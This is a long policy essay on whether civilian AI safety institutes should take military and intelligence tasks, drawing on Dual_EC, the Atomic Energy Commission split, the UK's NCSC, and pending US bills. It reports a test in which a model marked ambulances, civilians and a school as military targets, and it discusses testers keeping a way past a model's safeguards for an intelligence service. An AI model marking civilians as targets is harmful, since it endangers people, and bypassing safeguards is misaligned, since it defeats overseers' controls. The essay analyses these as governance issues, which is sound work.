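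The NSA's advice has also made NIST's standards stronger. The NSA improved part of the design of DES in the 1970s, and later corrected the Secure Hash Algorithm, which computers use to detect changes in data. But it also advocated cutting the DES key from 64 bits to 56, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut. To get the improvements without the shorter key, NIST needed people who could judge each of the NSA's proposals on its technical merits.

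### The 2014 review and the withdrawal

NIST advised against using Dual_EC within days of the disclosures and reopened the standard for comment. It also asked its outside advisory committee for a review. The committee appointed seven experts, who read NIST's records and questioned its staff. The experts praised NIST's candour, but they had limited evidence. NIST did not invite anyone from the NSA at first, and when it later contacted the agency, nobody from there came to the main meeting. NIST's lawyers were also still reviewing some of the documents when Felten wrote.

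The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more specialists, develop standards openly and be able to reject the NSA's advice. It also asked NIST's leaders to review the legal duty to consult the NSA and seek changes where that duty hindered NIST's work. Cerf wrote that NIST could not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto" by the NSA.

NIST accepted much of this. It removed Dual_EC from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015. In its formal reply, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It directed another $6 million to its cryptography work, created an appeals procedure and began to rewrite its memorandum with the NSA. It continued to work with the NSA, as the law required.

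The US institute borrows expertise from other agencies, so its staff might be in the same position as NIST's staff were with elliptic curves, able to follow an expert's recommendation but not to judge it. If the NSA advised that one kind of hacking test was unnecessary, the institute would need someone with enough expertise to challenge that advice.

The mechanism of Dual_EC is harder to apply to AI safety institutes. Developers build a standard into their products, so one hidden flaw can reach all of them and remain for years after the standard changes. An evaluation report only describes a model, so a false one could mislead buyers or reassure the public but wouldn't give its author access to anyone's computer. Other testers can also repeat the evaluation if the model is available to download.

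Besides writing reports, the institutes publish testing software and guidelines, and the US institute is helping to write the rules that federal agencies will use to assess AI models. If a security agency persuaded the institute to leave a weakness out of those rules, every agency that followed them would miss that weakness. Making the software and rules public might not get such a gap fixed quickly. Dual_EC was public too, but NIST didn't advise against it until 2013, eight years after researchers had found the problem.

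A closer parallel would be testers finding a way past a model's safeguards and keeping it for an intelligence service instead of reporting it to the developer. The developer would have no reason to suspect the flaw, and everyone who relied on the safeguards would remain exposed. There is no public evidence that either institute has done this.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Splitting an agency with conflicting duties leaves neither half responsible for both. The United States split the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to put nuclear energy under civilian control. The commission produced nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety.

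Critics came to believe that the Atomic Energy Commission was putting the promotion of nuclear power ahead of safety. In the mid-1960s the commission had scientists re-estimate the damage that the worst reactor accident could do. The results were worse than those of its 1957 study, and the commission withheld them from the public until 1973. Withholding the results was enough to mislead the public about the danger without falsifying anything, and the commission had a motive to withhold them because it also wanted people to accept reactors.

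Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. The split gave the regulators their own leaders and budget. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from the old agency.

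The split separated promotion from regulation but kept civilian and military work together, since nuclear weapons went to the same agency as energy research. It is therefore a better precedent for the US institute's place in the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, than for its ties to the NSA. An unwelcome finding about an American model would belong to an agency that promotes the industry, much as the accident study did.

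The differences are also large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence, so its independence affects what companies may do. The US institute can only report what it finds, so separating it without giving it more power might make it easier to ignore. The old Atomic Energy Commission also had thousands of employees to divide, whereas splitting 30 evaluators between two bodies could leave each with too few specialists and more dependent on borrowed ones.

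### The NSA stays in one piece

President Obama appointed a review group after the Snowden disclosures, and in December 2013 it proposed splitting the NSA, an idea more relevant to NIST's problem. The NSA's intelligence side collected foreign communications, while its smaller defensive side, the Information Assurance Directorate, protected American systems. The group advised making the defensive side a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also advised the government to support strong encryption standards and not undermine them.

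The case for a split rested on a conflict over software flaws. A defender who finds one wants the maker to repair it, while a spy may want to keep it secret. If both work for the same director, companies have reason to wonder what will happen to anything they report. The argument against a split is that attackers and defenders need the same rare skills and learn from each other's discoveries, and separating them would make that learning harder.

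Obama didn't adopt the proposal. In 2016 the NSA did the opposite and merged the two sides into a single operations directorate. It set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, which restored a separate defensive organisation but kept it under the same director. Because the proposed separation has never been tried, nobody can say whether it would have won back the trust lost over Dual_EC.

The conflict applies almost unchanged to AI evaluation. When a model finds a new flaw in common software, its testers face the same choice between having it fixed and exploiting it. The US institute is already outside the NSA, as the review group wanted the defenders to be. But under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are covered because of their hacking ability, so the institute's separation from the NSA does little to resolve the conflict.

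### A public body inside GCHQ

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is the best example of deliberately combining civilian and security work. It opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, bringing together GCHQ's defensive experts and several smaller bodies. Its founders wanted it to use secret intelligence about attackers while dealing openly with the people being targeted. It has offices in London and a public website, and it advises companies and families as well as ministries.

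Official reviews of the centre's practical work have been favourable. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in March 2019 that a tool from the centre had led to 54.5 million fake emails being blocked in a year. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. The tool probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because Britain's share also drops when attacks on other countries increase. Parliament's committee on national security strategy valued the centre's expertise in 2018 but worried that expectations of it were outgrowing its resources.

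These reviews show that a body inside an intelligence agency can serve the public well. They don't show whether GCHQ's other work ever changed the centre's advice, because the auditors didn't set out to measure that. It would also be difficult to find out, since the evidence would be a warning that the centre never issued.

The centre has been willing to publish an unfavourable technical judgement. Its head chaired the board that oversaw the testing of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to British networks. This process looks much like an AI evaluation, because it involved privileged access to a company's product and a public verdict. But Huawei was a foreign company that security officials already distrusted. An unfavourable finding about a product that GCHQ itself wanted to use would be a harder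 test of the centre's willingness to publish.

Britain also has a procedure for the conflict that the American review group described, and GCHQ published it in 2018. When GCHQ staff find an unknown flaw in software, by default they tell the maker. They keep it secret only if officials decide that its intelligence value outweighs the benefit of disclosing it. The centre's head chairs the senior committee that oversees these decisions, so an official responsible for defence has a strong voice in them, but that official works within GCHQ.

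Much of this would suit AI testing. A shared employer would make it easier to compare a model's abilities with what real attackers do. The public and GCHQ also agree most on cyber defence, because both want British networks to be hard to break into. But an institute inside GCHQ might struggle to defend research on other subjects, such as how chatbots influence voters, when money was short.

The centre could also earn trust in a way that an AI institute can't easily copy, because a company that follows its advice can check whether fewer fake emails arrive. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with weakened safeguards has no similar check, and would have to take GCHQ's word that only the testers had used it.

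## Should a civilian safety institute refuse military and intelligence tasks?

Refusing all work for armed forces or intelligence services would do the most to reassure a developer that doubted an institute's motives. But it would also have drawbacks, and hardly anyone in the published debate calls for it.

### Three positions

An institute that refused all military and intelligence tasks would still test models for hacking ability and weapons knowledge, because those tests protect the public. It would publish whatever results it safely could, and a defence ministry could read them like anyone else. But it would turn down any study the ministry asked for, including a defensive one.

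Critics who might be expected to say that a civilian institute should refuse military and intelligence tasks stop short of doing so. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) concludes that governments may have to keep military AI systems separate from commercial models. An institute that tests commercial models would then have little to offer an army, but the proposal is about the models, not who tests them. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects to the NSA's power over testing and says that officials are censoring CAISI, a civilian body with a public mission, but accepts that defending national security systems against hackers is important.

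A less strict institute would accept only defensive and advisory work. It could borrow classified knowledge, warn security agencies about threats and help them protect their systems, but it wouldn't choose or improve a model for military or intelligence use. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) comes close to this position. It argues that intelligence agencies should help assess models because they know a great deal about hacking, but shouldn't be in charge of the work because AI affects far more than security. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) proposes that reviews of cyber risks start with voluntary testing at CAISI. Neither addresses whether CAISI should help an army choose a model, so the position described here is stricter than what either proposes.

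The remaining option is to integrate the institute fully with security agencies or hand evaluation over to them. In May 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence house a centre for evaluating new models, according to a Washington Post report that Uren relays. The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides. CAISI took down its announcement of new agreements with developers because of what the newspaper called "sensitivity" at the White House. The order Trump signed in June didn't create the centre.

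*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly proposes giving the American national laboratories a new AI hub for defence science, which would also evaluate how adversaries might use AI. This proposal is close to the third position but does not fully match it, because the hub could exist alongside a civilian institute.

A sensible refusal policy would rule out work for the armed forces but allow scrutiny of them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a civilian-led board of technical experts oversee any central project to build artificial general intelligence, despite the project's military importance. Its precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in a defence law for fiscal 1989 and whose members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate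 Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for AI researchers to work with diplomats on limits to military AI. An institute that avoided every military question could not help with either oversight or arms control.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the buyer's interest

A government that has bought or wants to buy a model has a stake in what testers find. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept sued to obtain to describe close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. CAISI has testing agreements with all four companies.

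Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a buyer's interest can affect its judgement of risk. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that private suppliers shouldn't decide how it uses technology it has acquired, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

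Within about a week, the Defense Department treated Anthropic's model as both essential and a threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. Days later, in late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The military continued to use Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post account in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

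The Pentagon had issued the designation under two laws, and courts split on whether it was valid. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under one law as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the company had no backdoor into models running in national security systems, and that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the second law didn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to stop it doing military work.

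Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

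The rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had opened its cyber security model, Mythos 5.2, to approved teams in the American public sector. The Pentagon also has not always rejected limits on use. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out use for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

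If the Pentagon had asked CAISI in February whether Claude was a supply chain risk, any finding would have helped one side in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. CAISI also belonged to a government whose president was ordering agencies to drop the company. These are good reasons to keep an institute out of decisions about particular suppliers, even if its staff are honest.

The case also shows a possible downside of refusal. Part of the dispute was technical, and by Lin's account the Pentagon got that part wrong. Evaluators who knew the model might have corrected the error early. But they might not have changed the outcome in the appeals court, because the majority relied on Anthropic's open admission that it builds restrictions into Claude.

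Buyers of AI models also have reason to want honest tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the military and private companies will be slow to adopt the most powerful models until they are confident the models are reliable and controllable.

Refusing is also harder for an institute than it was for Anthropic. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But it could sue, and it won one of its two cases. The White House can replace an institute's director, as it did with Collin Burns. A refusal would last only if a law or a determined minister supported it.

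### Secrecy

Hickok's main complaint about the NSA's new role is that outsiders can't check how it uses its power. The June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out where the threshold for a covered model lies or whether officials apply it consistently. Some of the people who build the models may not know either, if they lack security clearances. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks vehicle safety, it publishes at least some of the criteria, and courts and journalists can eventually examine the records.

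She concedes that a secret benchmark has its uses, but it doesn't rule out a report to Congress.

Refusing security tasks may not keep an institute transparent. The White House stopped CAISI's public assessments, which were its ordinary work, and refusing military commissions wouldn't have protected them. In Britain, an institute with a defence partnership continued to publish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, rates that institute's accountability as "adequate" and finds that its reports and free software provide more transparency than any voluntary regime. It also notes that members of Parliament have questioned the institute's independence.

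Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection to classified studies than to contact with security agencies in general. An institute loses little by warning a cyber defence agency about a finding before publishing it. But if it spends six months on a study it can never mention, the public gets nothing it can check.

### Trust

Developers have so far tolerated a lot in their dealings with the government. Anthropic had more reason than any other company to distrust the government, yet Lin noted that officials were still discussing a possible collaboration with the company on Mythos for sensitive uses. OpenAI works for the Pentagon and also supports federal testing, possibly at CAISI.

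Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI the administration's best chance of keeping a cooperative relationship with developers, and they worry more about the government punishing developers than about CAISI doing military work. After the government cut off access to Mythos in June, a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to report them. If they are right, CAISI wouldn't reassure developers much by refusing Pentagon work, because the Commerce Department could still restrict their products.

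Foreign governments may care more about who does the testing. Hickok expects very few of them to trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and foreign companies may hesitate to depend on models that Washington can switch off overnight. But close allies evidently don't object to security ties as such, since Britain and Canada agreed in October to share sensitive reporting between their institutes through intelligence channels. Security work is more likely to damage trust in countries outside those alliances, whose citizens use the same models.

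There is no public evidence that evaluators have left either the British or the American institute because of military work. But an institute as small as CAISI would suffer if even a few people who had joined to protect the public resigned over a military task.

### Elicitation and attack

How well a model performs depends partly on the software built around it. Uren describes how Mozilla found about 270 flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla stressed how much the software it had built to steer the models, combine them and filter out false alarms mattered. With that software, even an older model had found an impressive number of unknown flaws. An institute that becomes good at elicitation therefore has expertise that an offensive cyber unit would want.

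But Mozilla is a browser maker, and it published an account of its methods. Others are learning the same skills. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk, though Anthropic hasn't said how many were serious or how many had been fixed. An armed force that wants such help can hire it. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor, one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says would previously have taken a larger team several months.

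An institute therefore adds most to offensive capability when it has a model that others can't yet use. Refusing offensive tasks keeps its staff from using what they learn in an attack, but someone else still could if the institute shares its methods for defensive reasons.

### Does defence work lower the standard of safety?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute have a broader objection about what counts as safe. Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that the debate over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and finding targets. They pointed out that commercial models learn from personal data, which can help an army track people.

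Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that defence use is lowering the level of safety that people demand. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who asked how much risk a society should accept from a technology and suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr thought experts should estimate such risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI, companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that decision by appealing to an arms race with China.

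According to the paper, a general score for hacking or chemistry doesn't show that a model can safely help to find targets. Similarly, regulators certify an aircraft design for particular conditions and have no general test for "vehicles". The paper includes a scale that engineers use for safety systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest level no more than 0.01%. To be 95% confident that a system meets the lowest level, a tester needs 29 independent trials without a failure. The highest level requires about 30,000.

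Ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated attack, can show that a model is dangerous but almost nothing about whether it is reliable. An army that treated a high capability score as proof that a model was ready for battle would make the mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. They say that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima made it when it was supposed to write a framework for testing such models, and that the British institute has taken a similar approach. They also fear that low military standards will spread to policing, energy and border control.

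This is a strong argument against using an institute's scores to approve weapons, but a weaker one against tests for danger, which aren't meant to certify anything. The paper also treats many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. In cyber security, Mythos's success in the British simulation has since undermined that judgement.

Testing does not always speed up military adoption, either. The paper itself reports that the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses. An institute that found such weaknesses could give cautious officers better evidence. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made a related case for studying faults in the systems themselves, and compared a focus on misuse to worrying about the pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

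Khlaaf and Myers West want the armed forces to keep their established safety standards and democratic bodies to set limits on the risks of AI. They don't ask civilian institutes to avoid military and intelligence work. An institute could meet their objection fairly well by refusing to certify military systems and explaining publicly why its tests can't justify certification.

### What classified knowledge adds

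An evaluator who doesn't know which step weapons programmes usually fail at can't tell whether a model has provided the help needed to complete that step. Some of that knowledge is secret, so an institute that uses only public information will sometimes overestimate or underestimate a risk.

How much secret knowledge a test requires depends on the subject. FedScoop reports that experts wrote DualChem's questions and that evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. A company can therefore hire at least some of the expertise needed. In cyber security, companies hold much of the evidence. Google reported in May 2026 that state-backed and criminal groups were using automated sign-ups and relays to get anonymous access to the best models, sometimes through free trials. Uren wants the government to bring the companies together to find out how well these methods work. An intelligence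 service could add what it knows about the groups using them.

Uren also notes that biological and chemical weapons aren't really the NSA's field. Different agencies keep different secrets, so a single intelligence agency handling all evaluation wouldn't have all the relevant ones.

An institute that needs secret knowledge for its own tests has good reason to borrow experts and security clearances from other agencies, but this need doesn't in itself justify doing tasks for those agencies. In practice, the institute may find it hard to borrow without doing such tasks, because an agency that lends specialists will probably expect something in return.

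### Experts, money and influence

Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that CAISI has the deepest AI expertise in the American government and that most other agencies lack such expertise. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) found weaknesses in all three bodies that the June order put in charge. CISA was short of staff, the NSA had lost leaders in a political purge the year before, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but not about AI risks in general. It seems wasteful for each agency to build a separate team when good evaluators are scarce.

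But some duplication is useful. A second team can catch the first team's mistakes, and NIST's experience with Dual_EC shows the risk of having only the security agency understand a subject. The scarcity of evaluators is also a reason not to lend them, since their own institute needs them.

There is little evidence from the United States that security work brings a safety institute more money. CAISI's agreement to classified testing brought no visible rise in its regular budget or influence. Britain's institute has defence ties and far more money, but nobody has shown that the ties explain the funding.

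Congress offers another route to funding. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to give NIST more money because the country that best understands advanced AI will be best able to use it. Security officials might accept that argument, and an institute could make it to Congress without taking military commissions.

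### Would a security agency test alone?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies can't respond to an AI threat, the military or the intelligence agencies will be an easy fallback. Both know their own fields, but they tend towards secrecy and central control and have traditionally had little part in regulating domestic industry. They might then test models in secret, leaving companies and civil society few ways to challenge the testing. Models that anyone can download would be especially at risk of a ban, because without civilian tests for them, security officials could easily persuade political leaders that there was no other option.

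This is probably the best reason for a civilian institute to stay involved, but it doesn't mean the institute must accept every military task. The danger they describe comes from civilian weakness, and an institute can be very good at testing for cyber risks and still refuse to choose models for the army.

CAISI's experience also suggests that cooperation doesn't protect a civilian role. It chaired the TRAINS taskforce, agreed to classified testing and hadn't publicly refused anything, yet the president put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models were covered. A less cooperative institute might have lost even more, and Cairncross's centre might then have gone ahead, but there is no way to test this.

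The Brennan Center wants Congress to act instead, because only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such a body could refuse military work and keep its civilian role, because no executive order could transfer its legal duties to the NSA.

### Three tasks

The table applies each position to a particular request. Supporters of these positions have mostly not discussed such cases, so the entries are inferences from their general arguments.

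| Task | Refuse all tasks | Defence and advice only | Integrate or hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes, as the institute's own study | Yes, with classified help and early warnings to agencies | Yes, but a security agency or national laboratory leads |
| Choose a model for military planning | No | No, though it may publish general guidance on testing | Yes |
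| Improve a model's performance in an offensive cyber operation | No | No | Possible, if evaluators and operators work for the same agency |

Everyone agrees that somebody in government should run the pathogen test, but they disagree about who should lead it and who should hear the result. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that defences against biological attack take much longer to prepare than software repairs. Governments may need to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment, watch for new pathogens and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Much of that work falls to health agencies and private companies, which can't act on a warning that stays inside an intelligence service. If a model supplied a missing laboratory step, testers could keep the step secret and still tell vaccine makers what kind of pathogen to prepare for. The need to share such warnings is a strong reason for a civilian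 institute not to hand the subject over completely, even if a national laboratory has the best facilities for the test.

The positions differ more sharply on military planning. In November 2026 Vals AI, an American evaluation company, published a test in which models drew boxes around military targets in battlefield images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to a plain request. In some scenes it also marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians.

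A second part of the test used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. American missiles reportedly hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did.

Without knowing this, a planning staff might choose the worse model, and civilians could die as a result. People who care about protecting civilians therefore have a reason to want the institute to help. But Vals AI published its results for everyone, including people who want to ban such uses. Anthropic called its models' behaviour "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. No automated filter blocked the researchers' requests, although the same companies filter questions about biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues had complained about this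 imbalance two years earlier.

A civilian institute could run a public test like this one without accepting a task from an army, and all three positions allow this. A commissioned study would add the army's own data and plans and identify the best model for them. Supporters of integration can fairly argue that only such a study measures what the planners need to know. But it would also be secret, favour one supplier, and use the institute's reputation to support a decision about war. The armed forces can run the study themselves or hire a company, so there is little need for a civilian institute to do it.

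None of these writers asks a civilian institute to improve a model for a cyber attack. Even Cairncross's centre was supposed to evaluate models, not operate them. But a thorough danger test may involve the same technical work as preparing an attack. Suppose an institute spends a month adjusting a model until it can get through a monitored practice network, so that defenders know what to expect. Cyber Command then asks for the settings. The institute has already done most of what an operator would need, even though it hasn't worked on any operation.

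Supporters of defensive work would refuse to tune the model for Cyber Command but might well give the same settings to the NSA to protect government networks. One person directs both organisations, so their position depends on the recipient keeping defence and attack separate, which an institute can't observe. An institute that refused all such tasks could avoid this problem, but it would also have to withhold the settings from the NSA's defenders, which might leave some networks open to an attack that the institute already knew how to carry out.

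## Which rules could protect independence if an institute does both?

An institute that works for security agencies can lose control of its research through an explicit order, such as the White House's June 2026 instruction to stop publishing. It can also lose control without any order, as its staff spend more and more of their time on security requests. A rule that protects against one danger may not protect against the other.

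### Eight possible rules

If a statute fixes an institute's mission, only the legislature can change what the institute has to do. The Computer Security Act of 1987 protected NIST from the NSA in this way. But a law can protect the wrong work. In early 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Such a statute might protect CAISI's work on standards but leave its model testing unprotected. A legal limit on what an institute may study also doesn't control who uses its findings, as the EU's exclusion of purely military systems shows.

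A rule that requests be written and published would leave a record of who asked the institute for what. A security agency would have to state its question, how much staff time it expected the work to take and what it planned to do with the answer. For secret work, the public entry might give only the agency, the broad subject and the staff hours, and legislators with security clearances could read the rest. The rule would have to cover informal requests too, because the White House reportedly used one to have CAISI's officials report to it.

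The director could have the right to refuse a task that fell outside the mission, took too many people or could never be published. The security agency could appeal to the minister, who would have to answer in writing. Under the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA, NIST's work stopped while the two agencies settled a dispute. An institute would need the opposite rule, which would pause the security agency's task and let the institute's own research continue.

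If the law gave the director a fixed term of perhaps five years and limited the reasons for removal, the director could refuse a request or publish an awkward report without risking dismissal. American courts may not uphold limits on removal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. An official appointed by a cabinet member may be in a stronger legal position.

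An institute could assign security requests to separate teams with their own computers and data storage. Managers would then have to record a transfer to move anyone from public research to security work. Researchers who had never seen secret material could also publish more easily, since nobody would need to check their papers for it.

Researchers currently need permission to publish. Under a rule of publication by default, the institute would instead publish every evaluation after a set period, such as 60 days after the developer receives it, unless a named official explained in writing why part of it must stay secret. Dangerous details would go into a classified annex for cleared legislators.

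Agreements with developers could limit what the government may do with test results and models. For example, a contract could allow testing and the repair of safeguards but forbid testers from giving an intelligence unit a model with reduced safeguards or a way to bypass a model's refusals. A company could enforce these limits by withdrawing its models, but only if it learned of a breach.

In an outside review, experts with security clearances, perhaps chosen by the legislature or a scientific academy, would have access to the institute's secret studies and internal records. They would publish their judgement but keep the details secret. They would also need the power to call witnesses. When outside experts reviewed NIST's encryption work in 2014, nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting.

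### What the American proposals contain

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the US institute into law, cleared the House science committee on 25 June 2026. The American Institute of Physics page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later step.

The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the institute in NIST and let it hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, so it might need to borrow fewer from other agencies. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from offering amendments that would have brought the sum closer to $100 million.

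The bill provides for both classified and unclassified evaluations and requires the director to consult the defense secretary and members of the intelligence community. It doesn't limit what these officials may ask for. The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to its release, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. But the clause doesn't stop an intelligence agency from using the information in an operation.

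Two other provisions would strengthen the civilian side. The White House would have to include the director in any process on AI policy. Under that rule, CAISI would have taken part in preparing the executive order of June 2026. The director would also publish a definition of the systems the law covers, which would exist alongside the executive order's classified threshold for covered models.

Under the June text of the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study moving the institute out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department, though Transformer writes that the bill "calls for" the study. Some lawmakers have instead discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. A move to the War Department would make most of the eight rules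 ineffective, because a military request would then be an instruction from the department that runs the institute.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for three years. The institute could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licensed, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. These fees would make it harder for politicians to cut off the institute's funding, but would also make the institute more dependent on the companies it tests.

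The draft goes further than the committee's bill in directing the institute to work for other agencies. Its duties would include "producing resources for agencies" to evaluate AI systems "to best fulfill the missions of such agencies". If that includes the Pentagon, as it appears to, the institute would be legally required to help it test models for military use. The director would also have to consult the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies when developing evaluation methods. The NSA influenced NIST's encryption standard at the development stage, and the draft doesn't require the institute to publish the advice it receives.

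The sponsors later divided the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, and for a December vote on a combined bill.

The November elections have changed the prospects for legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, but not requests from security agencies. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse,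 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the Senate's own bill to put the institute into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes voluntary standards, cybersecurity tools and safeguards against weapons threats, but no limit on security work. One of the sponsors, Maria Cantwell, is the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee and could lead it from January. In October, she and the Republican Mike Rounds urged the administration to require independent testing of AI models, according to Johnson's (2026) *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

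The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious plan, "CAISI+". The institute would stay in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a direct line to the National Security Council. GAO would review the institute after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific rigour. Neither House proposal provides for such outside review, but CAISI+ sets no limit on security tasks either.

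### Would any rule have stopped the order of June 2026?

The table applies each rule to two cases, the order to stop publishing and a gradual shift of staff time towards security requests. The entries are judgements about how the rules would probably work, since no institute has tried them together.

| Rule | Order to stop publishing | Gradual move of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Mission in statute | No difference, unless the law requires publication | No difference, unless the law reserves money for public research |
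| Written and published requests | Exposes it, if the rule covers White House instructions | Detects it, if entries include staff time |
| Right to refuse | No difference, since the order wasn't a task | May slow it but doesn't reveal it |
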